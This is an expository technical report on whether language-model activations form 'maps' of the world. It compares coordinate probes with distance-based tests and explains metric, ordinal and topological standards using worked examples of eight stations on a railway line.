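# When a Neural Network's Geometry Counts as a Map: Preserving Distances, Rankings or Neighbourhoods

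## Comparing a network's activations with the layout of the world

A neural network turns an input, such as a word or an image, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Between layers, the input exists only as a list of numbers, called its activation. In Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, the activation for a city's name has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. A single activation doesn't look like geography, but many together might. If the activations for Paris and Brussels resemble each other more than either resembles the activation for Sydney, and if this pattern holds across thousands of cities, then the network's arrangement of cities has something in common with their world layout, meaning their true arrangement on the globe. Researchers have looked for such correspondences with places, dates, the squares of a game board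 and the intersections of a street grid, and when they find one, they often say that the network contains a map.

There is less agreement on how closely activations must match the world to count as a map. They could preserve the true distances between cities, only the ranking of those distances, or only which cities are neighbours. Each of these claims about a network requires different evidence.

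### Activations as points, and the table of distances

Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. In the same way, an activation of 4,096 numbers specifies a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Neuroscientists describe brain activity in the same way. In Kriegeskorte and Kievit's *Representational geometry* (2013), each neuron is one dimension, the pattern of activity an object evokes is a single point, and the content of the representation lies in the geometry of all the points together.

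The usual measure of distance between two activations is straight-line (or Euclidean) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. This extends Pythagoras's theorem to any number of dimensions. The main alternative is cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two activations as seen from the origin, the point where every number is zero. It equals one minus the cosine of that angle, so it is 0 for two activations in the same direction and 1 for two at right angles.

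The choice between straight-line and cosine distance matters because adding the same vector to every activation leaves straight-line distances unchanged but generally changes cosine distances, which depend on where the origin is. *Representational models*, a paper on methods for analysing brain activity, focuses on straight-line distance and a closely related measure partly because they do not depend on the resting baseline. When all activations have length 1, the squared straight-line distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so both measures rank pairs of items in the same order. In this report, "activation distance" means straight-line distance unless stated otherwise.

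A distance table lists the distance between every pair of items. Eight items form 28 pairs, and 40,000 items form about 800 million. Because the table drops the original axes, a researcher can compare a table from an 8,192-dimensional space with a table of kilometres without first deciding which of the 8,192 numbers corresponds to north. The idea is older than modern networks. In *Representation is representation of similarities*, Edelman (1998) adopts the psychologist Roger Shepard's notion of a second-order isomorphism, in which similarities among things in the world correspond to similarities among their representations, and no single representation has to resemble the thing it stands for.

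### The coordinate probe

The finding that made "map" a common word in this field came from a different tool, the coordinate probe. This is a regression, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict an item's coordinates from its activation. To predict latitude, a linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. It predicts longitude the same way, using a separate set of weights. The researcher fits the weights on some of the places and scores the predictions on the others.

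The usual score is R², the share of variance in the true coordinates that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean).

If eight stations lie at kilometres 1 to 8 of a railway line, their mean position is 4.5 and the squared deviations from it add up to 42. If a probe misses every station by half a kilometre, the squared errors add up to 2 and R² is 1 − 2/42, or about 0.95. A probe that always predicts 4.5 scores 0. A probe that misses every station by 3 kilometres does worse than that and scores 1 − 72/42, or about −0.71.

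Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, applied this method to the Llama-2 models. They fed the models the names of 39,585 places around the world and saved the activation at the last token (word fragment) of each name. Their probe was a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights to reduce overfitting. In the largest model, 60% of the way through the layers, it reached an R² of 0.911 on places left out of its training data. The R² was 0.864 for places within the United States and 0.359 for places within New York City, most of them obscure. Probes for time also did well, reaching 0.835 for the year in which a historical figure died. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A more flexible nonlinear probe did only slightly better on world places (0.926 against 0.911), so Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that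 the models encode location linearly.

The paper's stated aim was to "extract an actual map of the world", and its best-known figure plots the probe's predictions as a recognisable outline of the continents. Gurnee announced the result online as "a literal map of the world inside the activations of Llama-2", in a post that the blog entry *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023) reproduces. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus soon objected in *muddles about models*, by which time the paper had drawn 1.6 million views on X. He had little doubt about the results, but wrote that correlating where cities are with what people write about them "is no substitute for a map".

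Llama-2 is now several generations old, but the method is still used. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes for latitude and longitude at five layers of language models, and treats lower probe error as a sign of "more spatially structured hidden states". But a probe's ability to recover coordinates may not show that the activations themselves are arranged like the world.

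### Reading off coordinates and comparing relations

A researcher can use a probe to test whether some formula yields the items' coordinates from the network's activations, or a distance table to test whether the activations are arranged relative to one another as the items are in the world. Kriegeskorte and Kievit draw much the same distinction between finding what information can be read linearly from a representation and describing its geometry.

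A small invented case shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose that a network's activation for a town has three numbers: kilometres east, kilometres north, and a third that is 1,000 for ports and 0 for inland towns. A linear probe gives the third number a weight of zero and predicts every position perfectly. In the distance table, however, a port and an inland town 10 kilometres apart lie just over 1,000 units from each other, while two ports 300 kilometres apart lie only 300 units from each other. A probe can discard whatever is irrelevant to the coordinates, whereas straight-line distance counts every number in the activation equally. (This cuts both ways. A poor match between the tables does not show that the network lacks the positions.)

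Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise the possibility that the activations record only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. Any two places in different countries would then be equally far apart, so Belgium would be no nearer to France than to New Zealand. A linear probe could still do well by giving each country's direction a weight equal to that country's latitude. It would put every place at the centre of its country, and all the information about where countries are would come from the probe's training data. Barenholtz (2026) later calculated in *World Properties without World Models* that placing each item at its country's average coordinates gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude on the same dataset, higher than the Llama-2 probes reached.

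To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one whole country at a time from the probe's training. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predictions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did; chance is 0.5. In the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was withheld. The probe tended to place the withheld countries in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own and that the probe memorises the conversion into human coordinates. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of membership features could produce the same pattern. If their reading is correct, the network represents where places are relative to one another, and a score for absolute latitude and longitude measures this only indirectly.

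Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, got different results from the two kinds of test on a network trained only on sequences of turns from random taxi routes through Manhattan. They averaged its activations at each intersection and fitted a linear probe to the averages. On intersections left out of the fitting, R² was 0.988 for both latitude and longitude, against 0.534 and 0.474 for the same network with random weights. By the measure that Gurnee and Tegmark used, the trained network has a very accurate map. But when Beckmann and colleagues clustered the intersections by the similarity of their activations, the clusters matched the sets of legal next moves much better than they matched location. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, the scores were 0.574 for legal moves and 0.192 for location. Two corners at opposite ends of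 Manhattan that permit the same turns can therefore have very similar activations. The comparison is imperfect because the probe score comes from layer 6 and the clustering from layer 18. Location also had some effect on similarity, since among intersections with the same legal moves, the closest pairs had somewhat more similar activations than the most distant ones.

Coordinates can also mislead in a simpler way. The computer scientist Ernie Davis, whom Marcus cites, noted that the Llama-2 probes treat longitude as a straight scale from −180 to 180 degrees. Fiji and Samoa lie on either side of the 180-degree line, about 10 degrees apart, but on that scale their longitudes differ by about 350. A table of distances over the globe's surface avoids this problem.

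### Three standards, by what each one permits

One way to say what a standard demands is to list the changes that a layout can undergo without violating it.

Metric preservation is the strictest of the three standards, because it requires activation distances to equal world distances up to one common scale factor. It permits only similarity transformations, which are rotation, reflection, shift and uniform rescaling, alone or combined. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that uniform rescaling preserves angles and multiplies every straight-line distance by the same factor. For example, turning a paper map upside down and photocopying it at half size doesn't change whether it meets this standard.

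*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) arranges these transformations in a nested series. Isometries, which don't allow rescaling, are a subset of similarities, which are a subset of affine transformations. Affine transformations also allow shearing and stretching in one direction. They keep straight lines straight but can change lengths and angles, which explains much of why probes and distance tables can give different results. Doubling the first number in every activation changes the distances between activations, but a linear probe can make the same predictions by halving its first weight (the ridge penalty makes a slight difference). The ranking of distances can change too. If one town is 1 kilometre east of a station and another is 1.5 kilometres north of it, doubling east–west distances makes the eastern town the farther one. Whether a comparison should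 ignore such stretching is debated. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that a measure of similarity between networks should ignore rotation and uniform scaling but not arbitrary invertible linear maps.

Ordinal preservation is a weaker requirement. Whenever one world distance is larger than another, the matching activation distance must also be larger, but how much larger does not matter. World distances of 1, 4 and 9 could become activation distances of 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 1.1 and 1.11.

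Topological preservation, the loosest standard, can mean two different things. The first is that each item keeps the same few nearest neighbours, whatever happens to the rest. The second is that the layout keeps its continuous shape: it may bend and stretch, but it may not tear and separate parts may not fuse, so a loop remains a loop.

If a layout keeps all distances exactly, it also keeps their ranking, and if it keeps the ranking, it also keeps each item's nearest neighbours. These implications can fail when the match is only approximate. In *The topology of representational geometry*, Brown and Farivar (2025) sampled 1,000 points from the surface of a hollow doughnut and flattened them into a ring. The rank correlation between the pairwise distances before and after flattening was 0.986, even though the doughnut's surface has two independent loops and the ring has only one.

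Researchers who compare networks with each other have begun to grade their claims in a similar way. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) first checks whether two networks select the same relations among items, and only then whether they assign similar distances to those relations.

### Eight stations on a line

The same railway line can be a test case for all three standards. In the world, the line has eight stations, numbered 1 to 8 and spaced 1 kilometre apart, so stations m steps apart are m kilometres apart. Three imaginary networks each arrange the stations differently.

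Layout A only rotates and shrinks the line. Station k has the activation (0.3k, 0.4k), so neighbouring stations are 0.5 apart. A probe with weights 1.2 and 1.6 recovers the kilometre mark exactly, since 1.2 × 0.3k + 1.6 × 0.4k = k. Cosine distance cannot distinguish the stations, because all eight activations point in the same direction from the origin and the cosine distance between any two is therefore zero.

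In layout B, stations m steps apart lie at distance √(2(1−e^(−m/2))). Every activation has length 1, and the cosine of the angle between two of them shrinks by the same proportion with each further step, from 0.61 at one step to 0.37 at two. The distances rise quickly at first, then level off towards a limit of √2, about 1.41. No flat drawing can show this layout accurately, because the eight points need seven dimensions. The formula follows a model from *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008), in which Diaconis, Goel and Holmes studied the voting records of members of the US House of Representatives. They reasoned that the rate at which two politicians disagree is a good measure of the distance between their positions when that distance is small, but a poor one when it is large. They therefore replaced each distance d with 1−e^(−d), which nearly equals d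 when d is small and levels off when d is large, and treated the result as a squared distance. Layout B does the same, apart from its units.

In layout C the line bends round 300 degrees of a circle of radius 1, leaving a 60-degree gap between the first and last stations. Neighbouring stations are still equally spaced, about 0.75 apart along the curve, but the table lists straight-line distances through the surrounding space.

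| Steps apart | Pairs | World distance (km) | Layout A | Layout B | Layout C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.32 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 2.50 | 1.35 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 3.50 | 1.39 | 1.00 |

In layout B the seventh step adds only about 0.01 to the distance, so a little noise in the activations would hide it. In layout C the distance between stations grows until they are four steps apart on the line and then shrinks, so that the two ends of the line are closer together than stations two steps apart.

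The activations of trained language models share some features with these layouts. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that the activations for ages and for letters of the alphabet lie along open curves, like the stations in layout C, though an open curve need not bend so far that its ends approach each other. The activations for weekdays and months follow their cyclic order. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), which examines years, dates and colours, reports a case in which cosine similarity is inconsistent with the true distance once items are far apart. Its hypothesis requires the two to correspond only at close range, as in layout B. For the years from 1900 to 1999, recent years lie farther apart than earlier ones even along the curve, a distortion that none of the three layouts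 includes.

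## Preserving distances

Metric preservation can be written as an equation. There must be one positive number c such that, for every pair of items,

activation distance = c × world distance.

The constant c only converts units, so the ratio between any two distances must stay the same. On the eight-station railway line, the longest distance is 7 times the shortest. In layout A, where c is 0.5, the ratio is still 7 (3.50 to 0.50). In layout B, it is only about 1.57 (1.39 to 0.89). A trained network is unlikely to satisfy the equation exactly for thousands of items, so researchers measure how far a layout departs from it.

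### Distortion

One approach is to divide each activation distance by the matching world distance and see how much the ratios vary. Linial's *Finite Metric Spaces* defines distortion as the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. A distortion of 1, as in layout A, means that all distances are preserved, whatever the value of c. In layout B the ratio is 0.887 for adjacent stations and 0.199 for the two ends of the line, which gives a distortion of 4.46. Someone who calibrated a scale bar on adjacent stations in layout B would measure the whole line as 1.57 kilometres instead of 7.

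A single bad pair can determine this score. Suppose a network arranges 40,000 places perfectly, except that two villages 1 kilometre apart have activations as far apart as those of places 1,000 kilometres apart. The distortion is at least 1,000. Vankadara and von Luxburg prove in *Measures of distortion for machine learning* that this worst-case measure is not robust to outliers. Their alternative, σ-distortion, is the variance of the ratios after each is divided by the average ratio. It is 0 for layout A and 0.22 for layout B. An averaged score like this is more useful for large sets of items, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular pair.

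### Stress

The other approach is to subtract. Raw stress is the sum, over all pairs, of the squared mismatch:

raw stress = Σ (world distance − activation distance)².

Layout A preserves distances perfectly, but its raw stress is 84 rather than zero because its units are not kilometres. Layout B has a raw stress of 163. If layout A shrinks further, until adjacent stations are 0.1 apart, its raw stress rises to 272, which is worse than layout B's.

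Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025) show in *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* that this problem affects real comparisons. They took three flat layouts of a well-known dataset of flower measurements, one of them random, and resized them. Depending on the sizes, ranking the three by stress could give any of the six possible orders, including those in which the random layout had the lowest stress. The common correction of dividing by the sum of squared world distances does not help, because that sum does not depend on the layout's size. Smelser and colleagues propose first multiplying the layout's distances by whatever factor makes the stress smallest, then dividing by that sum.

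For layout A the best factor is 2, and the stress falls to 0. For layout B the best factor is about 2.72, which leaves a stress of 47.8. The squared world distances add up to 336, so layout B's final score is 47.8/336, or 0.14. Even at this scale, layout B puts adjacent stations 2.4 kilometres apart and the two ends of the line 3.8 kilometres apart. Stress is calculated from errors in kilometres, not percentages, so a 10% error on a long distance adds far more to the stress than a 10% error on a short one.

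### Why a high correlation shows less

Papers on neural networks often report the Pearson correlation between the two lists of distances instead of distortion or stress. The difference between this and metric preservation is easiest to see in a Shepard diagram, a scatter plot with one point per pair of items, world distance on one axis and activation distance on the other. Metric preservation puts every point on a straight line through the origin. A Pearson correlation of 1 also requires a rising straight line, but the line doesn't have to pass through the origin.

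Adding 10 to every distance in layout A makes the distances run from 10.5 to 13.5. Eight points in enough dimensions can have exactly these distances. The correlation with world distance is still 1, but the longest distance is now only 1.29 times the shortest, a worse compression than in layout B.

| Score | Perfect value | Layout A | Layout B | Layout A with 10 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 1 | 1 | 4.46 | 5.44 |
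| Raw stress | 0 | 84 | 163 | 2,044 |
| Stress after best rescaling | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |

A researcher can have good reason to ignore an added constant. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) deals with brain recordings, where measurement noise makes even two identical patterns look different. If the noise is equal for all items, it adds the same amount to every squared distance, which doesn't affect a correlation. If some items are noisier than others, the correlation is biased, and the wrong model can score higher. Language models have no such measurement noise, but whatever is peculiar to each item, such as the spelling of a city's name, can inflate the distances similarly. A researcher who ignores that inflation is making a claim about the part of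 the activation that concerns location, and the distances between whole activations may still be badly out of proportion.

Diedrichsen and colleagues remove the bias by multiplying only pattern differences from independent measurements. This makes a distance of zero meaningful. They then compare the lists of distances with a cosine, which lets the scale vary but keeps the zero point fixed. The cosine contains the same information as rescaled stress, which equals one minus the squared cosine. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) orders the options from strictest to least strict. Squared error fixes both the scale and the zero point, the cosine lets the scale vary, Pearson correlation lets both vary, and rank correlation does not require a linear relationship. Of these, the cosine corresponds to metric preservation as defined here.

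A few long distances can also dominate a Pearson correlation. Imagine one city with four stations spaced 1 kilometre apart in a line, and another like it 1,000 kilometres away. A network places the two cities correctly but scrambles the stations within each into the order 3, 1, 4, 2, so no adjacent stations remain adjacent. The distortion is 9, but the correlation stays above 0.9999 because nearly all the variation in distance comes from whether a pair spans both cities. World maps can have the same problem, since a network that represented only which continent each place is on would get many of the largest differences roughly right.

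### Which distance in the world, and which in the network

All these scores require first choosing which distance to measure. The two poles are about 20,000 kilometres apart over the surface of the Earth (the great-circle distance) and about 12,700 kilometres apart in a straight line through it. For neighbouring cities, the two distances are almost the same. A network could therefore match one perfectly and fail to match the other, but only at long range.

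Some studies test which real-world distances a model's geometry preserves. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) compares three possible layouts for the stars: points on a sphere, points on a flat chart, and positions in three-dimensional space. The sphere fits best. The flat chart has a coordinate that jumps where the chart was cut open, and this coordinate contributed nothing to the distances between activations. Those distances also had no consistent relation to how far away the stars are. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) tests whether a text-embedding model represents longitude as a loop. In one comparison, the model's scores correlated at 0.93 with the true order of places around the globe, which suggests that it may, though a comparison using cities close to one another gave a weaker result. *Symmetry in language statistics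 shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives the geometry of embeddings from how often words occur together. When it computes distances between US states, it gives longitude less weight than latitude because a degree of longitude is shorter there.

Another difficulty is that straight-line distances sometimes cannot match route distances. In the smallest example, which Linial gives, three rail branches meet at a junction and each has one stop 1 kilometre from it. Any two stops are 2 kilometres apart by rail. Straight-line distances could match these only if the junction were exactly midway between each pair of stops. That would put all four points on one line, where three stops cannot all be 2 kilometres from each other. The best layout in any number of dimensions spreads the branches at 120 degrees and has a distortion of 1.15.

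The choice of distance between activations changes the score even when the activations stay the same. Layout B has a distortion of 4.46 by straight-line distance but 2.84 by cosine distance. Layout A has no distortion score by cosine distance because its cosine distances are all zero. A third option is path length, the distance along the curve or surface on which the activations lie.

### The case of a circle

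Suppose the world layout is a circle, such as the months of the year or the stops on a circular bus route, and distance is measured the shorter way round. Even if the activations lie evenly on a perfect circle of radius 1, the straight-line distances between them do not preserve the distances in the layout. Opposite points are π, or about 3.14, apart along the circle but only 2 apart across it, while for very close points the two distances are nearly equal. The ratio of straight-line to arc distance therefore falls from nearly 1 for very close points to about 0.64 for opposite points.

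No cleverer arrangement avoids this. Kurihara (2026), in *Least-distortion Euclidean embeddings of distance-regular graphs*, proves a formula for the smallest distortion that any straight-line layout can achieve for a large family of symmetrical networks of points. For a ring with an even number n of equally spaced items, it gives

smallest distortion = (n/2) × sin(π/n).

The minimum distortion is 1.53 for 8 items and 1.55 for the 12 months, and it approaches π/2, about 1.57, as the number of items grows. A distortion of 1.55 for the months would therefore not indicate a defective network, since no layout could do better. For other tables of distances, a researcher can compute the minimum before testing a network. As *Least-Distortion Euclidean Embeddings of Graphs* (2000) explains, an efficient algorithm can find the layout whose straight-line distances have the least distortion.

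Using path length removes the problem, because distances between activations along the circle are exactly proportional to those in the world. Distances along the bent line in layout C are also exactly proportional. Layout C has a distortion of 5.11 by straight-line distance, which is worse than layout B's, but along the curve each kilometre takes up 0.748 units and the distortion is 1.

A researcher has only scattered points and has to estimate the curve from them. A common method links each item to its k nearest neighbours and adds up the links along the shortest route between two items. This can fail, as in layout C, where station 1 is 0.73 from station 2, 1.00 from station 8 and 1.36 from station 3. With k = 2, the method links stations 1 and 8, the two ends of the line, and gives a distance of 1.00, although the route through all the stations is 5.11. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared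 Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* instead fits a smooth curve or surface to the activations and adds up 150 short steps along it for each pair.

### When path lengths must match

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley prove a theorem about the conditions under which a network would preserve path lengths. They define a feature, such as a year or a colour, as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two of them. Years can be the interval from 1900 to 1999, with the difference in years as the distance. Dates can be a circle of 365 days, with distance measured the shorter way round. The part of the activation that represents the feature is scaled to length 1.

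Their continuous correspondence hypothesis is that each value has its own activation and that small changes in the value make small changes in the activation. If the set of values is closed and bounded, small changes in the activation also correspond to small changes in the value. The activations then preserve topology in the sense of continuous shape, so a timeline becomes an unbroken curve that never crosses itself, and a circle becomes a loop.

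The hypothesis about distance is stronger. It holds that, for values close together,

cosine similarity = g(d²),

where d is the world distance and g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. The same g has to apply everywhere on the curve, but nobody needs to know what it is.

The theorem follows from looking at very short steps. For activations of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 × (1 − cosine similarity). When d is small, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero, a negative number. Substituting one into the other gives

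straight-line distance ≈ √(−2g′(0)) × d.

Each short step between activations is therefore the same multiple of the matching step in the world. If we add up the steps along a path and let them shrink until the approximation error vanishes, we find that the length of any path through the activations is √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the matching path in the world. In layout C, the cosine similarity of stations d kilometres apart is cos(0.748d), or about 1 − 0.28d² for small d. The formula then gives √0.56, or about 0.748 units per kilometre, as found above.

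Layout B shows why the smoothness condition matters. Its cosine similarity, e^(−d/2), also falls steadily with distance, but as a function of d² it is infinitely steep at zero, so the theorem does not apply. The hops between the eight stations add up to 6.2, but they would add up to 21.9 with a station every 100 metres and 221 with one every metre. The total grows without limit as stations are added, so the curve has no finite length.

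The theorem assumes much of what it concludes. Its hypothesis about distance already makes activation distances proportional to world distances at close range, with the same constant everywhere, and the proof extends this to long paths. This is useful because a local property is easier to check, but the theorem does not show that training produces such a g. (Modell and colleagues suggest that the curves bend because winding through several dimensions lets the next layer compute more functions of the value, such as its square, by linear operations.) The theorem also concerns path lengths in the world, so it would recover great-circle distances between cities but not straight-line distances through the Earth. *Matrix factorisation and the interpretation of geodesic distance* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2021) presents an earlier form of the idea, in which the points come from factorising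 a table of similarities and path lengths again encode the underlying distances.

### Colours, years and dates

Modell and colleagues tested their hypotheses on three features. For colours and dates, they used embeddings from a commercial OpenAI model, reduced to a few dimensions by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the points vary most. For the years 1900 to 1999, they used activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into simpler components, had isolated the part of these activations that represents years.

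The best-known result concerns the order of the years. Each year's distance along the curve from 1900 was estimated using links between nearest neighbours, and the resulting order was compared with the calendar. Spearman's rank correlation was above 0.99, and Kendall's, a stricter measure based on how many pairs of years are in the right order, was 0.97. This near-perfect order supports the continuous correspondence hypothesis, but it is not evidence that distances are preserved, because stretching any part of the curve would leave both correlations unchanged.

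When they tested whether distances were preserved, the stretching among recent years was evidence against it. They then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the one from 1900 to 1901. Path lengths now had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with world distances. The correlation was 0.97 for dates on a circle of 365 days. For colours on a circle of hues, they call the match only weakly plausible.

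The correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, because path lengths that followed the rejected logarithmic scale exactly would still have a correlation of about 0.93 with plain differences in years. Distances along a single curve also overlap. The path from 1900 to 1950 contains the path from 1900 to 1940, and the 4,950 distances between 100 years are all sums of the same 99 gaps. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* correlates path lengths among activations with path lengths among the model's outputs. In one of its comparisons, it excludes pairs of sample points on the same path because they would inflate the correlation by construction.

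The logarithmic scale came after the plain one had failed. This matters because some scale will always fit items on a line, since one can define the distance between two years as the length of curve between their activations. A claim that a network preserves distances in time is therefore testable only if the scale is fixed in advance. The logarithmic scale is still much less arbitrary than curve length, since its only constant is the model's release date. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025), which uses stress to choose among candidate layouts such as lines, circles and clusters, gives the general pattern some independent support. It finds that language models space days, weeks, months and years roughly evenly, which also amounts to a logarithmic scale, although these are durations rather than calendar years.

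The results also concern selected parts of the activations. Modell and colleagues report that distances tend to match a simple layout only after projection to a few dimensions, and that the discarded dimensions often contain clear structure of their own. They also report that false links between neighbours can cause enormous errors in path length, and that researchers often have to remove these links by hand. The evidence for dates is therefore that a low-dimensional part of the embedding approximately preserves distances around the year, measured along the curve. Straight-line distances between the full embeddings could still be far from satisfying the equation at the start of this section.

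## Preserving the ranking of distances

Ordinal preservation drops the constant c and keeps only the order of the distances. Sydney is about 60 times as far from Paris as Brussels is, but a network can meet this standard even if its activations place Sydney only 1.1 times as far from Paris as Brussels.

This standard has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form compares only distances that share an item, such as A to B and A to C, while the stronger form compares any two distances, such as A to B and C to D. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-point example of the difference. Suppose two towns are far apart on a railway line, one with two stations 1 kilometre apart and the other with two stations 2 kilometres apart. If a network shrinks the second gap to 1 kilometre, every comparison of distances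 from the same station keeps its result, because the other station in that town is still the nearest. But the two gaps are now equal, which violates the stronger form. The weaker form therefore lets each region have its own scale, so a network that spread out the places it had read most about could satisfy it but fail the stronger form.

Items can stay in order along a line without either form of the ranking being preserved. The logarithmic scale on which GPT-2 seems to arrange the years keeps them in calendar order, but not the ranking of the distances between them. On that scale 1959 is farther from 1950 than 1940 is, although 1959 is nine years away and 1940 is ten. 1998 and 1999 are also farther apart than 1900 and 1905. A near-perfect rank correlation between years and their positions on a curve is therefore a weaker result than a near-perfect rank correlation between two lists of distances.

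### Reading a Shepard diagram

The idea comes from psychology, where data often consist only of rankings. A person can judge that red looks more like orange than like green without being able to say how many times more. Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, credits two 1962 papers by Roger Shepard with starting the development of methods for such data. Multidimensional scaling places points so that their distances match a given table, and the title of Shepard's papers describes scaling "with an unknown distance function". Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional scaling by optimizing goodness of fit to a nonmetric hypothesis*, introduced a score for how well a layout fits the hypothesis that dissimilarities and distances increase together.

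A Shepard diagram, which plots the activation distance of each pair against its world distance, shows whether the activations preserve the ranking. If they preserve the metric, as in layout A, the points lie on a straight line through the origin. If they preserve only the ranking, as in layout B, the points lie on a curve that always rises. A fold or a shapeless cloud means that the activations don't preserve the ranking. Layout C gives a fold because its activation distances rise and then fall as world distance increases. In a cloud, the world distance of a pair doesn't help predict its activation distance.

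Diagrams of real networks are messier, with millions of points forming a thick band. The band can rise from left to right even when a large share of the pairs of points are out of order, so a researcher also needs a number that measures how well the ranking is preserved.

### Monotone regression and stress-1

Kruskal's score starts with a curve that never falls as world distance increases. Monotone regression fits this curve by replacing each activation distance d with a fitted value d̂, choosing the fitted values that make Σ(d − d̂)² as small as possible.

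One way to do this is to go through the pairs from the shortest world distance to the longest and average any neighbouring values that are out of order. In layout C the values rise from 1 to 4 kilometres (0.73, 1.36, 1.80, 1.99), then fall to 1.91 at 5 kilometres. Averaging the four pairs at 4 kilometres with the three at 5 gives 1.96. The value at 6 kilometres, 1.56, is lower still, and including it brings the average to 1.87. Including the 7-kilometre pair brings it to 1.78, which is less than the 1.80 at 3 kilometres, so the average has to include the 3-kilometre pairs too. The final curve rises from 0.73 to 1.36 to 1.79 and is flat from 3 kilometres onwards.

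Stress-1 measures the remaining misfit relative to the size of the layout:

stress-1 = √( Σ(d − d̂)² ÷ Σd² ).

Layout C's stress-1 is √(0.938/63.8), or 0.12. Two-thirds of the misfit comes from a single pair, the two ends of the line. Layout B's distances already rise, so its fitted values equal its actual ones and its stress-1 is 0.

If the curve had to be a straight line through the origin, the same formula would give the square root of the rescaled stress used for metric preservation. By that score, layouts B and C are almost equally poor, at 0.38 and 0.39. The formula separates them only when the curve is allowed to bend.

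Stress-1 can be low even when a network does not preserve the ranking of distances, because a flat line never falls and so counts as an acceptable curve. Suppose a network gives every station its own direction, unrelated to the others, so that all 28 distances are equal. Stress-1 is then 0, although the activations contain no information about where the stations are. If the distances are all within 1% of one another, stress-1 cannot exceed about 0.01, whatever their order. Kruskal was looking for layouts in a few dimensions, where many points cannot all be equally far apart. They easily can be in a space of thousands of dimensions, so a low stress-1 there is weak evidence of a preserved ranking.

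### Rank correlation

Rank correlation avoids this problem. Spearman's version replaces each distance with its position in the list from shortest to longest, gives tied distances their average position, and takes the Pearson correlation of the positions. It is 1 for layout B and 0.76 for layout C. Layout C's value is this high, even though its line bends so far that the ends nearly meet, because 22 of the 28 pairs are at most four steps apart, and over that range its distances still rise with the number of steps. A layout without a fold but with a good deal of noise could also give 0.76, which is a reason to look at the diagram as well.

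A rank correlation can be a stricter test than a Pearson correlation. In the earlier example of two distant cities with scrambled stations, the Pearson correlation was above 0.9999, but the rank correlation was 0.69. Ranking removes the gap between short and long distances that dominated the Pearson score, so errors within a city count as much as errors between cities.

### Counting comparisons

Soares and colleagues score the two forms of ordinal preservation with separate indices. Their Triplet Similarity Index is the share of comparisons with a shared item (is A nearer to B than to C?) that have the same answer in both layouts. Their Quadruplet Similarity Index is the equivalent share for comparisons between two pairs with no item in common (is A nearer to B than C is to D?). They designed both indices to compare one network's representations with another's, but the same indices can compare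 a network's representations with the layout of things in the world.

The eight stations allow 168 triplet comparisons. In layout C, 28 of them have a different answer from the railway line, and 18 of those are comparisons from the two end stations. Of the 210 quadruplet comparisons, 28 also differ.

| Score | Perfect value | Layout A | Layout B | Layout C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress-1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
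| Rank correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Triplet index | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Quadruplet index | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |

In the two-town example, the triplet index is 1 and the quadruplet index is 1/3. Four stations allow only three quadruplet comparisons, and equalising the gaps turns two of them into ties. If the second gap had shrunk from 2 kilometres to 1.1, both indices would have stayed at 1, because even the stronger form allows considerable stretching.

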